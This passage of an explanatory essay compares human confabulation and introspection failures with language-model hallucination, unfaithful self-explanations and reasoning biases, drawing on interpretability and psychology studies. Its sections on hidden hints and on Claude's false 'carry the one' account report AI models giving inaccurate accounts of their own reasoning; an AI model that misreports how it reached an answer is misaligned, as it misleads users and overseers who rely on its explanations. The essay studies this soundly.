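In Nguyen and colleagues' account, answering builds up first and refusal has to overcome it, which also differs from Anthropic's account, where refusal is the default and familiarity has to suppress it. The difference may come from the models or the questions. A question about Batkin depends on whether the model recognises a name, but with a question about a passage, someone can recognise every name and still need to notice that the answer isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues also left out wrong answers to answerable questions,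 so their study doesn't explain the three wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

### Hallucination neurons

Some researchers have tried to trace made-up answers to particular neurons, or single units, in a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the false answers from the true ones using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand.

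For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right about 84 percent of new trivia answers, compared with 65 percent when it used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give 50 percent. It also classified 96 percent of answers correctly when the questions were about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For Llama-3.1-8B, it was right only 43 percent of the time on the same questions, worse than guessing.

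When the researchers made these neurons more active, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and compare a model that makes things up with a person who lies to be liked. But lying, like bluffing, is not the error Hinton has in mind. The neurons also predicted false answers in the pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to please users, so they may at first have been signs of something else, such as a weakly supported answer.

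Later studies cast doubt on whether these neurons are the source of hallucinations. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for them in six fields, including law, finance and science. Predictions based on the neurons from one field scored 0.78 on new questions from that field but only 0.56 on questions from another, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that such neurons can help detect false answers. But 19 of the 22 they found in Gemma 3 4B behaved much like other neurons that the classifier had passed over, so the selection was partly arbitrary. Switching off nine of the 22 lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so much of this small drop may have had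 nothing to do with hallucination. A drop isn't surprising in any case, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers.

Most of this evidence suggests that the neurons are a sign of hallucination rather than a cause. Deleting the unknown-name pattern from Gemma 2 had a much larger effect, and is the closest parallel in these studies to a brain injury that makes someone confabulate.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

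Healthy people also claim to know things they can't know, which psychologists call over-claiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew financial terms, including some the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms, even when the researchers accounted for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not remove this link. In another experiment, taking an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert and more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist.

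This looks like the Karpathy error, because in both cases familiarity with the general subject stands in for knowledge of the particular thing. But the people only rated how familiar a term was and were never asked to explain it. Someone who says she knows a little about annualized credit might admit that she can't define it if asked. Her claim may also come from a belief that she knows finance and so ought to know the term. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened in Claude.

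Research on the feeling of knowing offers a closer comparison. People who can't recall an actor's name often feel that they know it, and can predict fairly well whether they would recognise it on a list. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that they infer this from clues, such as how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind when they try to answer, rather than sensing the name itself in memory. Whatever comes to mind adds to the feeling, even if it is wrong. In 2001 he and Ravit Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity acts first. If a question seems familiar enough, people search their memory, and the amount they find then affects how sure they feel.

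Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in models by asking them whether they could answer a question correctly. They measured the judgement as

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

so that J is near 1 when the model is about to say yes. To find where the judgement forms, they scrambled the name in a question and then restored the model's original activity one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through had the most effect. Earlier studies had located the retrieval of facts at about one-third.

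The team then trained seven models on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which ones they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B went from 39 to 51 percent correct, while the quality of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. If the judgements came directly from the stored facts, they should have improved too. They seem to depend on clues that normally accompany knowing the answer, and the training disrupted that connection.

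This fits Koriat's general idea that a feeling of knowing is an inference. It doesn't show that models use the same clues in the same order, and Fu and colleagues don't claim it does. One apparent difference from models is that when people learn a new fact, they usually come to feel that they know it without separate training.

### A shared procedure or a shared outline?

De Boer and colleagues write that people have a mental process that checks their memories, while language models have no built-in fact-checking. Some models do have an internal signal that affects whether they answer, but it tracks familiarity rather than truth.

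| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the content? | Memory, including fragments of real events | Weights that favour likely words |
| What checks it? | A feeling of rightness and slower reasoning, or a filter for what matters now | Features for known and unknown names, and parts that favour declining |
| What does the check depend on? | Mostly the memory that has come to mind | Mostly the question, before the answer begins |
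| What happens when it fails? | The person believes a false or outdated memory and may act on it | The model gives a plausible answer instead of declining |
| What can make it fail? | Damage to the frontal lobes | Adding a known-name feature or deleting the unknown-name one |

The table can support Hinton's view. Each system can produce plausible content whether or not it is true, and each has a separate mechanism that can stop it. When that mechanism fails, the content comes out as fluently as if it were correct. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* describes patients who resemble a model with an artificially strong known-name feature. New events feel familiar to these patients, who invent memories to explain why. By contrast, most people who have déjà vu don't come to believe they have lived through the moment before. In the patients, as in Claude, a false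 sense of familiarity leads to false details when nothing stops it.

Copying can hardly explain this likeness, because the training text doesn't describe how Gemma's features should suppress one another.

However, the model's check happens earlier. Moscovitch and Gilboa's patients retrieve something and then fail to reject it. The known-name features respond to the question, and Brzezinka could read the familiarity signal before the model had written anything. As far as anyone has shown, Claude did not think of pickleball and reject it before declining to name Batkin's sport. This makes the signal more like a feeling of knowing than like the check that fails in confabulation. A model that reviews its own draft comes closer to that check, but these studies mostly concern what happens before the model writes its first word.

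The questions about 1985 and Mexico show that confabulating patients can still say "I don't know" when anyone would, so they haven't lost the general ability to notice when they don't know something. By contrast, the Anthropic researchers overrode that very ability in Claude when they made it name a sport for Batkin.

A familiarity check is also an obvious solution to the problem both systems face. Checking whether a name is familiar is quicker than searching for every fact about it, and developers train chat models to answer some questions and decline others. A clerk who promised to find any document whose author appeared in his card index would make the Karpathy error too. So the two systems do share an outline, but that alone is only modest evidence that they use the same procedure.

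The case for a shared procedure is strongest for the feeling of knowing, which both people and models seem to judge from clues that can mislead them, but nobody has shown that they combine those clues in the same way. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of how models assess their own knowledge, mentions calls for more formal comparisons with people. Matic Šardi and Grega Repovš, in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs* (2025), propose giving people and models the same misleading questions and measuring people's accuracy and response times. Such a test could show whether familiar names mislead healthy people the way they misled Claude.

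The evidence so far suggests that clinical confabulation and AI hallucination come from different processes. The psychiatrist had a real memory of her patients but didn't notice that it belonged to the past. Claude had no memory of Karpathy writing the ImageNet paper, so it could not have mistaken an old memory for a current one.

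## Are false explanations of one's own behaviour the same error in people and models?

In the 1970s, two psychologists set out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

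Patients who confabulate after brain damage are often wrong about what happened, whereas the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) stocking experiment were wrong only about why they had just chosen a particular pair. *Telling More Than We Can Know* used this and other small experiments to argue that healthy people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. Language models also give false accounts of how they reached an answer.

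### Reasons that can't be right

In another of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled how often they gave related answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

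Some of the students may have been right to leave the cue out of their explanations. If 20 percent of students give an answer with the cue and 10 percent give it without the cue, about half of those who give it with the cue would have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a real influence, but not which of them were mistaken.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time, and no more than 26 percent including those they reported afterwards. They were no more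 likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.

People explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some of their reasons can't have been true, as when someone who had picked a blonde cited the woman's dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone cited a smile although the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. These people evidently still remembered something about why they had made their original choice.

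The most extreme cases come from people who had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat epilepsy. Afterwards, a picture on the left of a patient's view reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually can't speak. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient whose right hemisphere saw a snowstorm while the left saw a bird's foot. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a picture of a shovel, and his right hand picked a chicken. When the researchers asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. In another test, a split-brain patient stood up because his right hemisphere had read an instruction to stand. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

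Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that looks for reasons even when there are none. *Reason and less* warns that the differences between split-brain patients and ordinary people may be greater than the similarities, so this explanation may not apply to the shoppers. Surgery had kept the snow scene from reaching the part of the patient's brain that could speak, whereas the shoppers had not had this surgery.

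### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain themselves, they judge which causes are plausible. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties. He would then only need to check his memory to confirm that the people he strongly dislikes weren't there.

If this is right, someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application for a post at a crisis centre, varying five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would influence a person.

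| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgement of her intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-observation unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard is useful for language models.

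The experiment is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Each correlation seems to be based on only five details, and critics who reanalysed the results with other statistical tests concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might explain their choices more accurately if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

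*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tests the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and that the last one felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. This is a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't make her explanation correct, since she denied an influence that was probably there.

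### Carrying the one

The closest parallel in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. In the same study, the Transformer Circuits Thread researchers asked it for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

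Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three models that represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them somewhat like hours on a clock face.

Claude's explanation was partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The researchers saw only part of its computation, so they can't completely rule out a carry somewhere else. They traced how it produced the 95 but not how it produced the explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance. This is plausible, but one example doesn't establish it.

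### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers have larger samples of another kind of omission. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the hint appears there. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that such models often left the hint out. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

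Later studies looked separately at the reasoning and at the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* (2026) found an even wider gap in some models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 percent of the time but never in its answers.

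These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Both later studies counted keywords, so a response that noted the hint could count as a mention even if it didn't acknowledge that the model had followed the hint. The studies also tested different models.

In most of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning, whereas the shoppers don't seem to have noticed that the stockings' position affected their choice. Leaving something out of an answer is also different from denying it. The cases in which a model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer are more like the stocking study.

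Even these explanations may be less misleading than they look. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes models whose reasoning changed after a hint they never mentioned. One reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which led it to the hinted answer. The written steps may have produced the answer even though they left out the hint that prompted them. Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction between a process and its causes in the case of the stockings. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint takes effect by restarting a model's reasoning from different points and seeing how the final answers change.

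### Is the likeness inherited?

Claude and the shoppers both seem to have based their explanations on a general account of how such things are done. Claude learned that account from human writing, which raises the gaming problem again. Its training text must contain many descriptions of carrying the one, so we would expect it to give that explanation however it had added the numbers.

People also learn from others how to explain themselves, and Nisbett and Wilson list culture among the sources of our theories about behaviour. But a child at school usually learns to carry and to describe carrying in the same lesson, so her description will often be true. Claude seems to have learned to do addition and to explain it separately. It could also have repeated the usual answer to a common question without judging whether that answer was plausible. The split-brain patient can't have done that, because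 there is no usual answer to why one's left hand has picked a shovel.

Models can invent explanations for odd situations too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test that resembles the switched photographs. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the researcher filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When the researcher asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

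The researcher then repeated the test, this time adding the internal activity pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. The model now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding a different word's pattern did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier activity, which the researcher had falsified.

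People who accepted the wrong photograph did so without any such interference, which suggests a different cause. Claude accepted the word because something in its earlier activity matched it, while most of the people accepted a face that didn't match their earlier choice. This doesn't show that Claude knows its own choices better, since an irrelevant word is easier to spot than a switched face, and the researcher asked Claude outright whether the word was a mistake.

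### When models are right about themselves

Lindsey used the same technique to test whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models never claimed to notice one.

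Here the report changed when the internal state changed, a requirement that many true statements about oneself don't meet. For example, a model may correctly say that it is a language model only because it was trained to say so. Lindsey still warns that the rest of a reply, such as a remark that the thought felt intrusive, may be made up.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B noticed up to 54 percent of injections but named no more than 14 percent of the concepts correctly. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can tell that something is unusual but not what it is, and then makes up the content. They liken this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, but only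 the making up is alike, because the shoppers didn't notice anything unusual.

The first step may not be introspection either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell interference with their internal states from manipulation of their input text. The models may just be reacting to anything odd. In 29 percent of trials at one setting, Qwen3-235B also claimed to feel that it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

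Copying doesn't explain the ability well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one pretrained model claimed to notice an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model learned to tell the difference when training contrasted better answers with worse ones, but not when it was trained only to imitate the better answers. In the model whose workings the researchers traced, some features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that favour answering "no", much as the known-name features suppress the "can't answer" features.

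None of this shows that a model can observe why it gave a particular answer. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is a better test of that, and researchers have applied a version of it to models. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information the second lacked. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. They also suggested that a model may predict itself well because no other model is as similar to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. The evidence on people supports a similar conclusion, since some of them noticed the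 switched photographs or remembered the smile.

### Separating a shared procedure from copying

A better test asks about reasons that nobody could guess. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, for example between washing machines for a man called Gregor Samsa. Each machine had five attributes, such as price and noise, and the character's choice depended on the score

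U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄ + p₅s₅.

Each s is the machine's position between the lowest and highest possible values of an attribute, and each p is how much the character cares about that attribute. The researchers picked the p's at random and never stated them. They showed the model only which machine was the right choice, and in a separate conversation they asked it to state the p's.

Partway through training, the model already chose well, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. With more training, the correlation rose to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. General theories about washing machines can't explain the improvement, because the preferences were random. Smaller versions of the model learned to choose equally well but never became accurate about their reasons.

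The team then measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. So accurate reports tended to depend on the same parts as the choices themselves, which would not be expected if the explanations were copied.

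To find out whether people and models produce false reports, rather than true ones, by the same procedure, researchers could adapt the stocking study. Both would choose among lamps that differ only in position and in several made-up ratings. After choosing, half of the participants would read that buyers usually go by the R rating, and the other half would read that buyers usually go by the S rating. All would then explain their choice.

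What they read can't have influenced a choice they had already made. A model that only repeats familiar explanations should cite brightness or price in both groups. If it works as Nisbett and Wilson think people do, it should cite whichever rating it has just read about, but only when the lamp it chose scores well on that rating. If people and models both cited the rating, and stopped citing it under the same conditions, that would be good evidence that they share a procedure, even if the models first learned it from human writing.

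## Do people and models fail on the same reasoning problems, and for the same reason?

People and language models make some of the same mistakes about simple events. If a bowl of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup will keep cooling, but many people and many language models answer that it gets warmer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue from such errors that people and models share a mechanism.

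### A test of everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a gap and two ways to fill it. In the soup scenario, the choice is between "warmer" and "colder". In another, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around, and the choice is between "north" and "south" for where the painting is now. The answer is "north", because turning around doesn't move the painting. Other versions give the outcome and ask for the cause. For example, most people can work out that if Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, the soup was on the table.

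The researchers gave 142 people 55 questions each and tested 46 models. (One passage in the paper mentions 25 models, but the paper lists 46.) People were right 71 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model whose answers best fitted people's, was right 61 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much higher Gemma scored the right option than the wrong one, so a negative number means it tended to score the wrong one higher.

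| Scenario | People's accuracy | Gemma's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
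| North, south, east or west of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| North, south, east or west of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all 22 groups of questions (11 kinds of scenario, each in two versions), the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's preference was 0.89. Simple word statistics don't explain the match, because the models' scores still predicted people's accuracy after the researchers controlled for how common each sequence of words was and how probable it was according to GPT-2, an old model.

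Carelessness doesn't fully explain people's errors either. The researchers tested a second group (70 people according to the main text, 49 according to the methods) and later repeated questions the participants had got wrong. Someone who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again, and participants wrote down reasons for their wrong answers.

### Sorting the attention heads

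Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of these answers in the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. They wrote six variants of each scenario. Three changed a relevant detail, such as putting the painting south of Ali instead of north. The other three changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.

They gave the model the original scenario but replaced the output of a single head with the output it had produced for one of the variants. They measured the effect on

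D = score for the right answer − score for the wrong answer.

Suppose D is 3 for the painting (the figures here are invented). If a head's output from the mountain variant lowers D to 1, but its output from the "south" variant lowers D only to 2.8, the head responds mainly to content, and the researchers call it content-sensitive. A head with the opposite pattern is abstraction-sensitive, because it responds to the relation "north of" whatever the object is.

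Finally, they switched off more and more heads of each kind. Switching off even a few content-sensitive heads weakened the match between Gemma's answers and people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off heads at random. The results were similar when they combined 15 models. They conclude that models answer as people do because of pattern matching, and that people probably rely heavily on it too.

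### Does the conclusion hold for people?

The researchers switched off parts of the models but not of people, so the evidence about people is only behavioural. The result in the models would also be much the same whether people match patterns or reach their answers some other way. In a further test, the researchers changed only the object in a scenario. When coffee was on the table, 79 percent of people said it would get colder if the stove was turned on, but fewer than 1 percent said this about stew. A model can show the same difference only if some part of it responds to the difference between coffee and stew, so removing such parts is bound to make its answers less like people's.

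People, though, might well be imagining two different scenes. Stew on a table beside a lit stove is probably about to go on the stove, because Ali must have turned it on for some reason. Coffee on a table is probably there for someone to drink. Someone who understands heat could therefore give both of the usual answers. In that case, part of the error comes from the question, which doesn't say what Ali is doing. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely answer.

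Their explanation of the painting scenario also fits their own figures badly. They suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely think in compass directions, while Chicago brings to mind a map. If so, nearby objects should be easier than distant ones when the question is about front and behind. They report this in their discussion, but their table shows the opposite (67 percent against 75 percent). Nearby objects were harder with both kinds of direction.

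The experiment on the heads needs a better control as well. Studdiford and Lupyan chose their random heads from the whole network, but content-sensitive heads tend to be in a model's earlier layers. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off random heads did. A model damaged early in its processing may match people less simply because it works badly. Cavus and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of "hallucination neurons" by choosing random neurons from the same layers.

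The correlation of 0.89 is between averages for whole groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. The test closest to the claim about pattern matching changed only the irrelevant object. In that test, the correlation between people and Gemma was only moderate, at 0.40, which means that people's results account for about 16 percent of the variation in Gemma's.

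### Do stronger models err more like people?

GPT-5.2 got 87 percent of the scenarios right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent, well above the human average. Both matched people's answers less well than weaker models did, because they avoided mistakes that people often make. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, but they couldn't examine the models' internal workings. Still, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for the questions that people more often got wrong, so the same questions were apparently hard for it too.

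Other studies seem to suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues found that larger and newer models matched human judgements better across their collection of experiments. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger share of the stronger models' mistakes were human-like.

Richardson and colleagues worked from a theory of how people reason. In one card-game problem, either Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if only the part about John is true. But about 60 percent of people in one experiment said it did follow. According to the theory, people treat the two alternatives as possible answers to a question, and Sally's king seems to settle the question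 in favour of the first.

The team used a program based on this theory to generate 383 new problems that it predicts people will get wrong, and gave them to 38 models. On average the models were right 41 percent of the time, and models that users rated more highly did no better. But when higher-rated models were wrong, a larger share of their errors tended to be the predicted fallacies (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which can also stop people from making such errors, corrected half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68 percent of GPT-4.5's.

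These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Many of Wu and colleagues' questions have no right answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. A model can get better at these only by judging more as people do. The soup question has a right answer that many people miss, so a model that improves on it will answer less like them. Richardson and colleagues measured only wrong answers, so a model could make fewer mistakes than before while a larger share of them matched the mistakes people make.

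The best model Wu and colleagues tested was far from matching people. It explained 59 percent of the variation in average human judgements on text experiments, whereas judgements from one half of the participants explained 93 percent of the variation in the other half's. Richardson and colleagues did not give their new problems to people, so they compared the models with the theory's predictions about people. They also state that the overlap in errors doesn't imply shared internal processes.

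### Copied errors

A model might make human errors just because it learned from text that people wrote. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles. Many people believe it causes arthritis, and models said so too. The researchers called such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model that repeats them is predicting human text well. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

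People mostly get the idea about knuckles from other people, so the person and the model have both repeated something they picked up. In that sense the error has the same cause in both, but we learn little from it about how either reasons.

Errors in logic are harder to trace to a particular source. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested five models from that period, including GPT-3.5, on arguments like these:

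- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Neither conclusion follows, because the readers in question may not be students. People are much more likely to accept the argument about essays because its conclusion is believable. In an earlier experiment, they accepted about 90 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The models also tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Even among arguments of the same type, the models did worse on those that people often got wrong and were less confident about those that took people longer. The researchers wrote new problems for the study, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

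The models' errors matched people's less closely on a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it. People tend to choose the D and the 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, and so did the models. But the models chose the D and the 3 less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule. This difference is uncertain, because scoring the models' answers another way made their errors look more human in some cases.

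Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarities. Models may copy bad inferences from human writing, or people and models may both have learned to rely on what is believable because it usually works. Most conclusions people come across in daily life are both believable and true, and a model that gives believable statements higher probability will predict most text well.

### Do the biases come from pretraining?

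Models would normally copy from human text during pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining matters more than post-training in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and a leading one. For example, they asked what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. A person's answer would move towards 74. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model's answer shifted the way a person's would.

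The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions that developers had used to post-train them. They trained each model on each set three times. The resulting bias scores depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the scores by pretrained model gave 0.10, grouping by instructions gave 0.03 and random grouping gave 0.01. The groups overlapped heavily in every case.

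This fits the copying explanation but doesn't establish it. The two pretrained models differ in size and design as well as in their training text, and Itzhak and colleagues don't identify which aspect of pretraining matters. Their results on beliefs and logic are also hard to explain by simple copying. Before post-training, neither model showed much effect of belief. After the developers' own post-training, T5 scored 0.50 for valid arguments and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias opposite to the human one. Both models had learned from human writing, so something besides the errors in that writing evidently determines which biases a model ends up with.

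The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that post-training can amplify biases when the people who rate a model's answers are biased. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), models often show human biases in exaggerated form. Copying could also explain the exaggeration, because if 60 percent of people choose a wrong answer, a model that always gives the most likely answer will choose it every time.

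Models can copy a bias they have just read about. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. These choices are no evidence that people like Tenits better, since they chose the larger amount each time. The models nevertheless came to favour Tenits.

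In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One summary reported that people count a loss almost twice as much as a gain, another that they count it only 1.07 times as much. The stronger the bias in the summary, the more the models avoided fair bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But they had told the models to answer using only the text provided, so the models may have been following that instruction. The experiments also put the human behaviour in the models' context, so they don't show how much models copy from their training text.

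Newer models avoid some of these errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the mistakes that earlier studies found on classic tests, possibly because they recognise the problems. An earlier study described in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that two models trained to reason in steps were better at resisting the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, but no better at resisting the other biases tested. A newer model can avoid an error because its training text discussed the trick question, and an older model's error can also have come from its training text.

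### Telling copying from convergence

The clearest evidence against copying would be a model making a human error that is absent from its training text. Lampinen and colleagues recommend changing the training data and seeing which biases remain. For example, researchers could train a small model on text about an invented world in which every argument is valid and most statements are true, then test it on invalid arguments. If the model accepted them more readily when their conclusions were believable in that world, it couldn't have copied this bias, because its training text contained no invalid arguments.

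There is a precedent in the past-tense debate. Rumelhart and McClelland's network produced "gived" although its training data contained only correct forms.

The soup error might be another example. In stories and in real life, something usually gets warmer when someone turns on a stove. A model could therefore learn to answer "warmer" from accurate text, and a person could learn it from being in kitchens. That would explain the shared error without the model copying people's mistakes, and it supports Studdiford and Lupyan better than their experiment on attention heads does. It still falls well short of showing that people and models use the same procedure, because there are many ways to rely on what usually happens.

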